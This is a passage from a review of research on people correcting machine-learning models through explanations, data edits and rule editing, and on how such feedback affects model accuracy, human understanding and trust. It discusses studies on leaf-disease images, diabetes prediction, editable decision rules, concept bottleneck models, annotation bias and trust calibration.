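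The researchers found no difference in perceived workload with the extra tools. The editing group rated their version as more helpful, at 4.8 on a six-point scale compared with 4.3.

### One rule for 2,410 leaf images

A plant biologist can often give feedback that covers a whole dataset at once. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves with Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease. They had 2,410 hyperspectral images of small leaf discs on agar, a nutrient jelly. Hyperspectral images record many wavelengths of light, including some that people can't see.

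The network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and on infected leaves) was 99%, which was suspiciously high because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. GradCAM maps showed that the network used the leaf when it classified a sample as healthy, but used the agar when it classified one as infected, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

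After looking at the predictions and maps, the biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason. To apply her judgement as a rule, the researchers made a mask for each image that covered everything except the leaf, and retrained the network with the GradCAM version of the RRR penalty. They call the interaction simulated because nobody corrected the images one by one. The study therefore shows how much a single expert judgement can achieve, but not how well a biologist would mark individual images.

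The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. For the last two rows, the researchers replaced the background of the test images with a uniform average.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99 | 95 |
| Average of the background areas | 81 | 87 |
| Average of the whole images | 50 | 82 |

After the correction, the maps stayed on the leaf and often picked out individual disease spots. This is weak evidence, because Schramowski and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the maps. The replaced backgrounds provide better evidence, because with one of them the original network did no better than guessing, while the corrected network reached 82%. But the corrected network did worse on both altered test sets than on the original images, so it may still have used the agar a little, or the uniform backgrounds may have confused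 it.

The same rule didn't work on ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the network kept using the background in some training runs, although the researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images don't contain. The biologist's feedback was correct in both cases, but the colour images didn't give the network enough other evidence to use instead of the background.

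The study compares the network before and after correction and has no comparison group of people. It didn't measure how the correction affected the biologist's understanding, trust or workload. The paper's survey on trust involved 106 other people, who watched a fictitious model and couldn't correct it.

### Healthcare workers who changed the training data

In *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), people corrected the training data instead of the explanation. A random forest predicted diabetes from eight measurements, using the records of 768 women. Users could remove a measurement, exclude patients above or below a chosen value, or let the program repair problems such as outliers. The model then retrained, and its explanations changed accordingly.

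Seventy healthcare workers, most of them under 30, had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy from 80%. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three dashboards. The first described the data, including its quality, the spread of each measurement and any suspicious values. The second described the model by listing its most important measurements and main decision rules. The third showed all of this information.

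Of the 18 people who used the combined dashboard, 16 improved the model, and the group ended with significantly higher accuracy than either of the other two. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that 59.25% of the data group and 40% of the model group made an improvement. Those percentages don't fit groups of 25 and 27, but they would if either the group sizes or the results were swapped. Final accuracy didn't differ between these two groups by a statistically significant amount.

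The next table shows the share of attempts that raised accuracy above its starting level and the average time users spent with the mouse over the controls for each successful attempt.

| Dashboard | Successful manual changes | Successful automatic repairs | Seconds per manual success | Seconds per automatic success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 64% | 43% | 18 | 62 |
| Model | 46% | 34% | 42 | 62 |
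| Both | 75% | 59% | 15 | 33 |

A likely reason for the model group's difficulties is that users can't work out what to fix from a list of important measurements, but can from a warning about implausible zeros in the data. In a separate study, the researchers interviewed 30 other healthcare workers, and 16 found explanations of the model alone insufficient or hard to act on. One saw that accuracy had risen but couldn't tell why.

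These effects may be smaller than reported. The dashboard showed accuracy on the test data, and people could try many changes and keep the best, so some of the improvement may be luck on that test set. The researchers also excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for not finishing the survey or the task. If the three groups started at about the same size, the group using the combined dashboard lost many more people than the others, and those who remained may have been unusually persistent.

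Users of the combined dashboard reported a higher workload. The three groups didn't differ significantly in trust, in how well they thought they understood the system, or in their scores on a test of it. Twelve of the 30 interviewees said that changing the data improved their understanding and trust. But six of the ten who saw only explanations of the model worried that a wrong change would make its predictions worse, and some suggested that a group of colleagues should approve changes first.

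### Rewriting the model's rules

CoExplain, a system by Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, presents a neural network as a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests such as whether a house is more than 50 years old. The user can rewrite the flowchart, and the program turns it into a neural network with the same structure. For a test x ≥ τ, the network gets two neurons, one for each answer:

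yes = σ(x − τ) and no = σ(τ − x)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If a path through the flowchart contains two tests with results p and q, another neuron computes max(0, p + q − 1), which equals 1 only when both results are 1. Since the user's rules are now a network, ordinary training can improve them. The user can ask the program to adjust only the thresholds τ, or to add and rearrange tests as well. Training minimises

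prediction error + λ₁ × change in the rules' predictions + λ₂ × change in the rules' structure

where both changes are relative to the user's own version. She sets λ₁ and λ₂ with sliders, and decides which of the suggested edits to accept.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with 43 people at a university. Fifteen could only read the model's rules, 14 could edit rules by hand, and 14 had the full system. Participants worked on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. The researchers split each dataset into two different populations. They trained the read-only model on one and used the other to write a guideline, which they gave all participants as background knowledge. The read-only model's rules therefore conflicted with the guideline. The editors started their own rules from the guideline.

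To measure understanding, the researchers asked people to predict the model's answers, first without looking at its rules and then with the rules in view. The prediction scores in the table are simple averages over the three tasks.

| Measure | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers predicted, rules hidden | 63% | 84% | 82% |
| Model's answers predicted, rules shown | 71% | 90% | 91% |
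| Model accuracy, original population | 79% | 60% | 70% |
| Model accuracy, guideline population | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| Edits | – | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editors predicted their models much better than readers did, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the "generation effect", the finding that people remember material better when they have produced it themselves. But the editors' models started from the guideline everyone had read, while the readers had to predict a model that contradicted it. People might have predicted a model that followed the guideline almost as well without ever editing a rule.

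Hand editing lowered accuracy on the original population by 19 points and raised it on the guideline population by 22, although the overall difference between groups on the guideline population wasn't statistically significant. The edits therefore repaired the model if it will serve the people the guideline describes, but seriously damaged it if it will not. Editors who had CoExplain's suggestions recovered about half of the loss on the original population and needed less than half the time that hand editors did. This comparison is easier to interpret because both groups of editors started from the guideline and only one had help.

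People don't always edit for accuracy. In an earlier study with 14 students, also by Chen and colleagues, most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". Some participants in the main study said they could trust the model because its predictions matched their own. This is a poor reason for trust when the model follows rules that the user wrote. The researchers acknowledge that editing can reinforce a user's mistakes if she knows little about the subject.

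### When people and models use concepts differently

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied concept bottleneck models, a kind of two-stage concept-based model. Users could change any concept's score with a slider and immediately see the new prediction. Each change affected only the current case and did not alter the trained model, so the model could make the same mistake on the next image.

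In one experiment, 12 dermatology specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or a harmless growth, and seven of them used the sliders. In another, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that recognised the cards and recommended a move. Of the 52 players who had the sliders, 23 used them.

Participants' changes usually made the concept scores more accurate, but mostly didn't improve the predictions and sometimes made them worse. The exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate by training it on cards of a different design. On the skin images, only 14 of 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weighted the concepts differently than people expected. A doctor may correct the concept that matters most to her and find that the correction hardly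 affects the prediction. In blackjack, some players may also have followed a different strategy from the one in the training data.

Not every change was meant as a correction, though. Furby and colleagues classified 160 of the 243 changes in blackjack as adjustments or exploration, and players reversed 60 of them. If someone moves a slider just to see what happens, a worse prediction isn't a failed correction. Players seemed to notice errors, since they made fewer changes over time when the model had identified the cards correctly but kept making about two per hand when it had not.

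Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. The dermatology participants agreed with its first diagnosis on 82% of the images where they didn't use the sliders and on 66% of those where they did. The model was right on 70% of the images, so the researchers suggest that the sliders helped people trust it to the right degree. It is at least as likely that people used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model. Slider users were also hardly more accurate than the others, at 78.6% compared with 78.0%.

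In blackjack, players agreed with the model 87% of the time when they used the sliders and 77% when they didn't. The 87% counts agreement with any prediction the model made during the hand, so each change gave a player another chance to agree. Counting only the final prediction lowers it to 83%. Even that may not reflect trust, because a player could have moved the sliders until the model recommended the move she had already chosen.

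Furby and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, in which participants permanently changed a concept model by removing concepts from it. The model faced data that differed from its training data. It performed better after the participants' removals than after random ones, and only slightly worse than after further training. People may therefore be good at spotting a concept that a model shouldn't use, even if they can't predict how much correcting a concept's score will matter.

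### Seeing an explanation or being able to change it

Of these studies, only the blackjack experiment can separate the benefit of seeing an explanation from the benefit of changing it while keeping the model the same. Some players saw only the recommended move, some also saw the concepts, and some had sliders as well. The table shows the percentage of correct moves and omits another version that added attribution maps.

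| What players had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Concepts shown | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Concepts and sliders, sliders unused | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Concepts and sliders, sliders used | 83.8 | 84.3 |

With the less accurate model, the difference between 75.7% and 84.3% may not be due to the sliders, because players chose whether to use them, and those who did may have been more attentive or better at the game. It is fairer to compare everyone who had sliders with everyone who saw only the concepts. With the accurate model, the slider group's average must lie between 83.8% and 86.6%, below the 91.0% of the group without sliders. With the less accurate model, the slider group's possible range includes the other group's average of 81.4%, so the sliders may have made no difference.

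Seeing the concepts did help a little, with a p-value of 0.042 on a one-sided test. Each group had only about 13 players, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the sliders. It also can't show the value of lasting corrections, because each change applied for only one hand. Furby and colleagues cite a similar result from Nguyen and colleagues, who let some people choose which parts of an image a classifier should use. The accuracy of these people was within one percentage point of the accuracy of people who saw fixed predictions.

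The other studies address narrower questions. Kulesza and colleagues gave one group both explanations and editing tools and the other group neither, so either could account for the gain. In EXMOS, everyone could change the data and saw some explanation, so the experiment compares kinds of explanation but can't show how people would have done without one. CoExplain had both readers and editors, but the two groups worked with different models.

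In CoExplain, each reader predicted the same model's output with and without seeing its rules, which gives an estimate of how much seeing them helps. The rules improved readers' predictions by 10.5 percentage points for income, 0.3 for house prices and 13.9 for heart disease. Readers always predicted without the rules first, so part of the gain may come from having a second try.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the two benefits either. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system football tactics, watched it explain what it had learned, and corrected it. The completeness of the learned programs rose by 16.68% on average, mostly after a single round of feedback. People's corrections helped, but we can't tell from this increase whether they needed the explanation to make them.

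An experiment on EluciDebug could answer the question with four groups. The first would only label messages, and the second would also see the explanations. The third would edit words without seeing which ones the classifier used, and the fourth would edit words and see the explanations. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether explanations lead to better corrections. Raghavan and colleagues' annotators worked much like the third group, because they picked out relevant words without seeing an explanation.

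Measuring understanding requires one more control, because editing changes the model that people have to understand. Each reader could receive one editor's finished model, with the same explanation, so that both predict the same model's behavior. To measure trust, it would help to include a group whose feedback never reaches the model, since *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) suggests that giving feedback can lower trust by making errors more noticeable.

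## How good are people's corrections?

A simulated user knows exactly which part of the input the model shouldn't rely on, and its answer doesn't depend on what the model showed it earlier. Real people can misplace a mark, defer to the model, or give a sensible reason that a model can't learn from.

### Moving a box onto a blurred face

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, measured how accurately people correct explanations in two experiments with 713 participants. Participants believed they were checking a classifier that had learned to find human faces, but the classifier didn't exist. The researchers heavily blurred photographs that each contained one face, then drew a box on each photograph to show the region the classifier had supposedly based its decision on. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or click where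 it should go. They couldn't resize the box, which was always the right size for the face.

In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 images. The box they were shown was exactly right in 24 images, covered a quarter of the correct area in eight, and missed it completely in the other eight. Pesenti and colleagues defined feedback accuracy as the share of the correct area that a participant's final box covered. The average was 0.76. A box that is off by a tenth of its width and a tenth of its height covers only 81% of the correct area, so many small slips can produce the same average as a few complete misses. The average therefore doesn't show how many images people got right.

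The scores are easier to judge when compared with the score of a person who confirms every box. The "before" column shows that baseline score, which follows from where the researchers put the boxes.

| Images | Correct area covered before feedback | Correct area covered after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Easy | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Difficult | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Model's box right | 1.00 | 0.80 |
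| Model's box wrong | 0.13 | 0.69 |

People improved the boxes overall but made them slightly worse on difficult images, mainly because they moved boxes that were already correct. On difficult images with a correct box, coverage fell from 1 to 0.67. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling participants to move any box that could be "even slightly" better placed. Pesenti and colleagues describe the feedback as high-quality, which is fair for the easy images. They chose the difficult images because people in a small pilot study did worst on them, so the result doesn't show how common such images are in practice.

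The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the order of the model's mistakes matters. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half of the session to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. Feedback accuracy was almost the same in all three groups, at 0.75 or 0.76.

They did find a small effect on agreement, meaning the overlap between a participant's final box and the model's box. On difficult images with a misplaced box, agreement was 0.19 in the group whose model improved and 0.24 in the other two. Correcting all these boxes perfectly would give a score of about 0.13, because half of them partly covered the face. People who saw many errors early were therefore a little less likely to accept a doubtful box later. Their questionnaire ratings of the model did not differ from the other groups' ratings.

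The second experiment tested whether impressions carry over from one session to the next. In the first session, 354 people saw a model that was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images. The researchers then told them that users' feedback was being used to update the model, and everyone saw the same second session, in which 60% of the boxes were right. Feedback accuracy in that session was 0.78 in all three groups, and agreement didn't differ significantly. The groups differed by one or two hundredths in how well they handled right and wrong boxes, which may be noise. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear about an update.

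No model learned from this feedback, so the experiments can't show whether 0.76 is accurate enough. That would depend on the method, since some tolerate incomplete marks far better than others. Recognising a face is also easier than a dermatologist's task of deciding whether something visible in the image is a legitimate reason for the diagnosis. Finally, everyone who placed a box had already seen the model's, so the experiments can't separate the influence of the model's answer from the difficulty of the images.

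### Why another study found stronger order effects

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) found that first impressions had clearer consequences. Students used a search tool that recognised actions and ingredients in 30 cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. The analysis covered 110 students, about half of whom saw the tool's strengths first.

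Students who saw the tool's strengths first gave more wrong answers about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors that the study's other factors left unexplained. However, students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at.

Explanations didn't remove either effect. Half of the students could see which video segments the tool had used and what it had detected in them. When asked to predict the tool's output on new frames, they were more confident than the other students but no more accurate. Both groups were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

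In both studies, people who met errors early relied less on the model afterwards. The effect differed in size, perhaps because the model was harder to check in one study than in the other. Nourani and colleagues' students had to watch videos to verify an answer, including videos that the tool said didn't match, so trusting the tool saved a lot of work. They chose which videos to inspect and couldn't correct the tool's output. Pesenti and colleagues' participants had everything they needed in one picture, and their whole task was to check the box. Neither study varied these features separately, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the timing of errors should matter little when a dermatologist looks for a colour patch under an attribution map, and more when a loan officer has to search old records to judge a rule.

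Another large experiment also found no lasting effect of first impressions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, and this made no difference to how people handled the next seven.

The effort of making a correction did affect how often people rejected figures. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer than the others did. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Correcting also takes more work than confirming in XIL, where people can usually confirm an explanation with one click but have to mark a region to correct it. A missing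 correction may therefore only mean that the person didn't want to do the extra work.

### Explanations can persuade people of a wrong answer

To find out whether explanations pull people towards the model's judgement, researchers need a comparison group that sees no explanation. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) had two such groups. In the study, 36 online workers judged from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve workers saw only the person's profile, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw both with a bar chart of the five features that had most influenced the prediction. Each worker labelled 20 profiles for a model early in training and 20 for one late in training. The model retrained after every label.

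In the table, the first number in each cell is for the early model and the second is for the late one. Workers rated their own workload on a five-point scale.

| What workers saw | Agreed with the model (%) | Labelled correctly (%) | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 55.0 / 47.9 | 66.7 / 54.2 | 2.08 / 2.25 |
| Profile and prediction | 58.3 / 55.8 | 62.1 / 58.8 | 2.71 / 2.67 |
| Profile, prediction and explanation | 62.9 / 60.0 | 63.3 / 55.0 | 3.00 / 3.14 |

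The effect of the explanations depended on how well a worker knew the task, which the researchers measured with 20 practice profiles. Workers who had done well in practice labelled more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone. Those who had done badly were less accurate with explanations, and more often agreed with the model when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues call this an anchoring effect. This is worrying for XIL because the people most likely to need an explanation's help were also the most likely to be misled by it. But each group had only 12 people and the p-values were 0.03 and 0.05, so the finding needs a larger test. The models in all three groups learned about equally well.

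Workload seemed to rise with the amount of information on the screen, but the increase from explanations was statistically significant only among people who already knew something about AI. Ghai and colleagues suggest that these people may have examined the explanations more carefully.

For the late model, workers labelled only 54% to 59% of the profiles correctly, little better than guessing. The program had picked the profiles the model was least certain about, and these were hard for people too. A simulated user would have labelled every one correctly, so simulations of this selection rule probably overstate how well it works with people.

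Workers who saw explanations could also comment on them, though the model didn't learn from the comments. They left 258 comments, of which 45% were too vague to use. Of the remaining 142 comments, 81 were about how much weight a feature should have, as in "Too much weight put into being married". These typically dealt with one feature and gave no exact value. Only 28 were requests to remove a feature, add one or reverse its effect. CAIPI lets people mark features only as irrelevant, so it could use only a small part of this feedback.

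Some comments came from misreading the chart. One worker objected that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000", although the model had predicted less. The model's starting estimate strongly favored a lower income because most people in the data earned less than 80,000. The chart showed this starting estimate as a bar, but the worker had apparently not understood it. A program that acted on the objection would have corrected a fault the model didn't have.

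### When a good reason doesn't help the model

A person can mark exactly the right evidence and still not help the model. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested this in *What to Learn, and How* with BERT, a 2018 language model far weaker than current ones. In one of their datasets, MultiRC, the model has to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. Annotators had marked the two to four sentences that a reader needs to answer the question.

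Carton and colleagues trained BERT on full passages, then tested it on only the sentences marked as rationales. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the rationales contained useful information. But BERT got 26% of the examples wrong when it saw only the rationale, and it would have answered 27% of those correctly with the full passage. Showing only the rationale therefore changed about 7% of all answers from right to wrong. It must have changed about 13% from wrong to right to produce the net gain of six points.

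Not all of the spoiled answers are the annotators' fault, since BERT had trained only on full passages and a few isolated sentences may have confused it. But some rationales do leave out something the model needs. One claim in FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, is that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The article says that it belongs to the Wanda Group, but the annotator hadn't marked that sentence. The researchers' best model picked out that sentence but still judged the claim to be true.

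Rationales can also make a task too easy. In E-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, annotators followed different marking instructions depending on the label. When BERT was trained on the marked words as well as the full text, its accuracy on the marked words was close to 100%. Carton and colleagues think the choice of words gave away the label, which would mean the marks had introduced a new shortcut.

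To compare different kinds of marking error, they damaged the MultiRC rationales at random. The rationales remained more useful than the full passage until about 40% of their words were missing. Adding as many irrelevant words as the rationale contained did much less harm, so annotators for this task should mark too much rather than too little. On FEVER and E-SNLI, rationales had to keep more than 90% of their words to help at all. The advice to mark generously doesn't apply to marking wrong reasons, because marking too much could stop the model from using real evidence.

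Carton and colleagues then used the rationales in training. In the standard approach, one network learns to select the words that people marked, and a second answers from the selected words. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Trained without rationales | Standard training on rationales | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
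| E-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Standard training on correct human rationales made the model less accurate on two of the three datasets. The best versions allowed for the weaknesses of rationales by letting the second network see the whole text, with the selected words tagged as important. On MultiRC and E-SNLI, they also penalised missed words more heavily than unnecessary ones. The researchers picked the best of 72 versions for MultiRC and FEVER and of 36 for E-SNLI, so the gains may be somewhat overstated, and the gain on E-SNLI wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also tried ignoring the rationales that misled BERT, but this didn't help on any dataset.

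### Which errors cancel out

A common remedy for unreliable feedback is to ask several people and combine their answers. Suppose n people mark the position of the same face and a program averages their marks. If their individual errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n

where b is the error they all share and σ measures how widely their marks scatter around it. Asking more people reduces the second term but does nothing to the first. Averaging therefore works well for hurried clicks and shaky outlines. If the blur makes a hand look like a face to almost everyone, a hundred more people will put the box on the hand too.

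Beck and colleagues' experiment contained both kinds of error. People caught 82% of wrong figures that resulted from a simple slip, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for which emissions count. If five people checked each figure independently at these rates and the majority decided, they would catch about 96% of the slips but only 18% of the rule-based errors, because voting makes the result worse when most people are wrong. A majority could also reject a valid but unfamiliar cue, such as "ct" in earnings reports.

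The model can lead several people to make the same error. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes of quotes from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. People who saw suggestions adopted many of them, and the majority's labels moved towards the model's. The labels were matters of interpretation, so the change wasn't necessarily for the worse, but voting didn't cancel the model's influence. If five dermatologists correct the same attribution map, their agreement is similarly weaker evidence than if they had marked the image without seeing the map.

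Ghai and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the explanation. This should reduce anchoring, but it can't supply knowledge that the whole group lacks. To fill that gap, a developer needs at least one reviewer who knows the subject and a way for that person to overrule the majority. People can also disagree without anyone making an error. Workers in Ghai and colleagues' study differed over whether it was fair to use features such as gender to predict income, and someone has to settle this before a program combines their answers.

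## Does correcting a model lead people to trust it too much or too little?

Repairing a model's mistakes one after another might make it seem worse than it is, while watching its explanations improve might make it seem better than it is. Experiments have found that people's opinions shift in both directions, but most asked people what they thought of the model and didn't observe whether they relied on it.

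### When is trust justified?

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model less trustworthy would change how much the person trusts it. Suppose a dermatologist trusts a skin-cancer network because its maps highlight the lesions. If the maps would look just as good for a network that relied on the coloured patches, her trust is unwarranted, even if her own network is sound. Distrust is warranted if the model's failings cause it. Some researchers use "justified trust" more narrowly, and one definition in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) requires that users can reliably predict the model's output.

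*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes trust as calibrated when its level matches the system's trustworthiness. Over-trust leads people to rely on a system too much, and under-trust leads them to rely on it too little.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, an observable behaviour. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Trust and reliance can differ, since a person may have to use a system she distrusts. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) cites experiments in which people's trust ratings didn't match their actions. Even so, most studies measure trust with a short questionnaire, according to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023).

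To tell whether people trust a model too much or too little, a study has to count how often they accept its right answers and its wrong answers separately, because two people can agree with a model equally often but accept different answers. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One person accepts all 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the model 80% of the time, but the first makes 100 correct decisions and the second makes 68.

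### Students who watched a machine learn

Teso and Kersting asked 17 undergraduates on a deep-learning course about a machine that was learning to classify black-and-white images of three by three pixels. An image was positive if both top corners were white. The students saw three sessions of five rounds, and every session used the same images, predictions and correct labels. The machine was wrong in the first three rounds of each session and right in the last two.

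The first session had no explanations. In the other two, each prediction came with the two pixels that had supposedly mattered most. The explanations in the second session showed the two top corners from the fourth round onwards, while those in the third never consistently showed the corners. The table shows how many of the 17 students answered yes to each question.

| Question | No explanations | Explanations became correct | Explanations stayed wrong |
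|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify images correctly? | 11 (65%) | 13 (76%) | 5 (29%) |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 (35%) | 11 (65%) | 2 (12%) |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 14 (82%) | 12 (71%) | 7 (41%) |

Teso and Kersting conclude that explanations adjust trust appropriately. The students distinguished a good explanation from a bad one, and their doubts in the third session were reasonable. Two correct answers in a row are weak evidence of learning, because a machine that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. Most students still wanted further checks after seeing correct explanations.

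However, the students only watched another person supply labels in a story, and nobody corrected an explanation, so the questionnaire can't show how correcting explanations affects trust. It also gave the students no way to tell whether the explanations were faithful.

### Good explanations of the wrong examples

Faithful explanations can also mislead people if they cover only examples on which the model does well. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) calls this narrative bias. It can arise when a program chooses examples on which the model is uncertain, as many correction loops do. Such a program is unlikely to choose "unknown unknowns", which are mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

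One illustration of the problem uses 100 red points on a plane, arranged in 25 small clusters on a grid, with 941 blue points filling the space between. A classifier starts with five labelled points, which cover only a few of the red clusters. It has low confidence near the edges of those clusters and misclassifies the other clusters with high confidence. The program keeps selecting points near the edges for the user to label, and the classifier improves there. The user sees a run of correct predictions with sensible explanations, and might conclude that the classifier works everywhere.

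In a follow-up two months later, Popordanoska and colleagues measured the bias as the model's F1 on the examples shown to the user minus its F1 on test data. (Their printed formula uses errors instead of F1, which reverses the sign.) On the red and blue points, choosing uncertain examples gave an average bias of 0.34 and an average test F1 of 0.52, so the model's average F1 on the examples shown to the user was about 0.86.

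The effect depends on the model having such hidden faults. On 15 standard datasets, choosing uncertain examples gave a negative bias in 12 cases. Uncertain examples are usually hard ones, so they tend to make a model look worse than it is. The bias became positive on all 15 only after the researchers planted faults by flipping the labels of 10 out of 100 clusters and giving those examples 25 times the usual weight. The sizes of these positive biases are hard to interpret because many exceed 1, which is impossible for a difference between two F1 scores. On this evidence, the usual way of choosing examples could lead people to trust a model too much or too little, depending on where its mistakes lie.

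### Letting the person look for mistakes

Popordanoska and colleagues propose changing both the explanation and who chooses the examples. A program summarises the whole model, typically in 5 to 30 rules. One rule from a dataset on hepatitis predicts death for patients aged between 38.5 and 48.5 whose alkaline phosphatase, a blood measurement, is above 73. The person looks for a rule that seems wrong and supplies an example that contradicts it. The model retrains, the program writes new rules, and the cycle repeats. Both changes are necessary. If the program still chose the examples, the person could see a bad rule but could not give the model an example that contradicts it.

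In simulations, this method averaged an F1 of 0.70 on the red and blue points, compared with 0.52 for choosing uncertain examples. The advantage was much less consistent on the 15 datasets with planted faults, where the method scored higher on seven, the same on three and lower on five.

The new method also had the lowest bias on every dataset, but this is weak evidence about trust. The simulated user always looked for a mistake, so it mostly supplied examples the model got wrong. On many datasets the bias was exactly minus the test F1, which means the model scored zero on those examples. A person who judged the model by those examples alone would trust it far too little. Popordanoska and colleagues point out that a person would also see the rules, and they interpret a low score only as a sign that the rules help to find mistakes.

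A less attentive simulated user picked the worst rule 50–80% of the time instead of about 90%, and the results changed little. But even this user never mistook a correct prediction for an error, because the simulation used the right labels. A doctor would need to know enough to recognise a bad rule, and would also need a faithful summary of the model. The rules reproduced the model's predictions imperfectly, with an F1 usually above 0.8. No people took part in either study, so the claim that narrative bias causes over-trust is still a prediction.

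A simpler safeguard is to mix randomly chosen examples into the session, though a short session may still miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 2% of cases, there is about a 36% chance that 50 random examples will include no affected cases.

### Feedback on a weak model and a strong one

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual test of justified trust, in which researchers vary how trustworthy a system is and see whether people's reliance changes. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues used ratings in two similar experiments, each with 180 online workers. A naive Bayes classifier sorted emails by whether they were about hockey or baseball. The weak model was trained on 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate, while the strong one was trained on 200 and was 94.4% accurate.

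Each worker reviewed 20 predictions, of which the weak model got 15 right and the strong model 18. Half of the workers saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. A third of the workers gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the model's labels, and a third specified which three words should matter. The researchers said the model would learn from the feedback after the session, so no worker saw it change.

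The table shows the percentage of people who agreed that they would trust the model to sort their boss's emails. Each figure comes from about 30 people.

| Feedback to the model | Weak, no explanation | Weak, explanation | Strong, no explanation | Strong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 30 | 90 | 73 |
| Labels | 73 | 38 | 70 | 77 |
| Important words | 77 | 45 | 63 | 83 |

With the weak model, both kinds of feedback raised trust and explanations lowered it. The explanations revealed how poor the model's reasons were. They also made people more frustrated, especially those who could not give feedback. With the strong model, neither explanations nor feedback had a consistent effect, but people who had to suggest words without seeing the model's own words trusted the model significantly less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback.

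Comparing the two experiments suggests that explanations helped people tell a weak model from a strong one. Among people who suggested words without seeing an explanation, 77% trusted the weak model and 63% trusted the strong one. With explanations, 45% trusted the weak model and 83% trusted the strong one. People who corrected labels showed a similar pattern. Smith-Renner and colleagues didn't test this comparison, and the two experiments had different participants, so it needs a direct test. If it holds, asking people for feedback without showing them the model's reasons risks misplaced trust.

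People who trusted the weak model more after giving it feedback weren't entirely wrong, since they may have been anticipating an improvement that their feedback could produce. When the researchers later trained the models on each person's feedback, the weak model's average accuracy rose to 83.6% with labels and 86.2% with words, and the strong model's rose to 95.1% and 95.8%. Seeing explanations made almost no difference to how much people's feedback helped.

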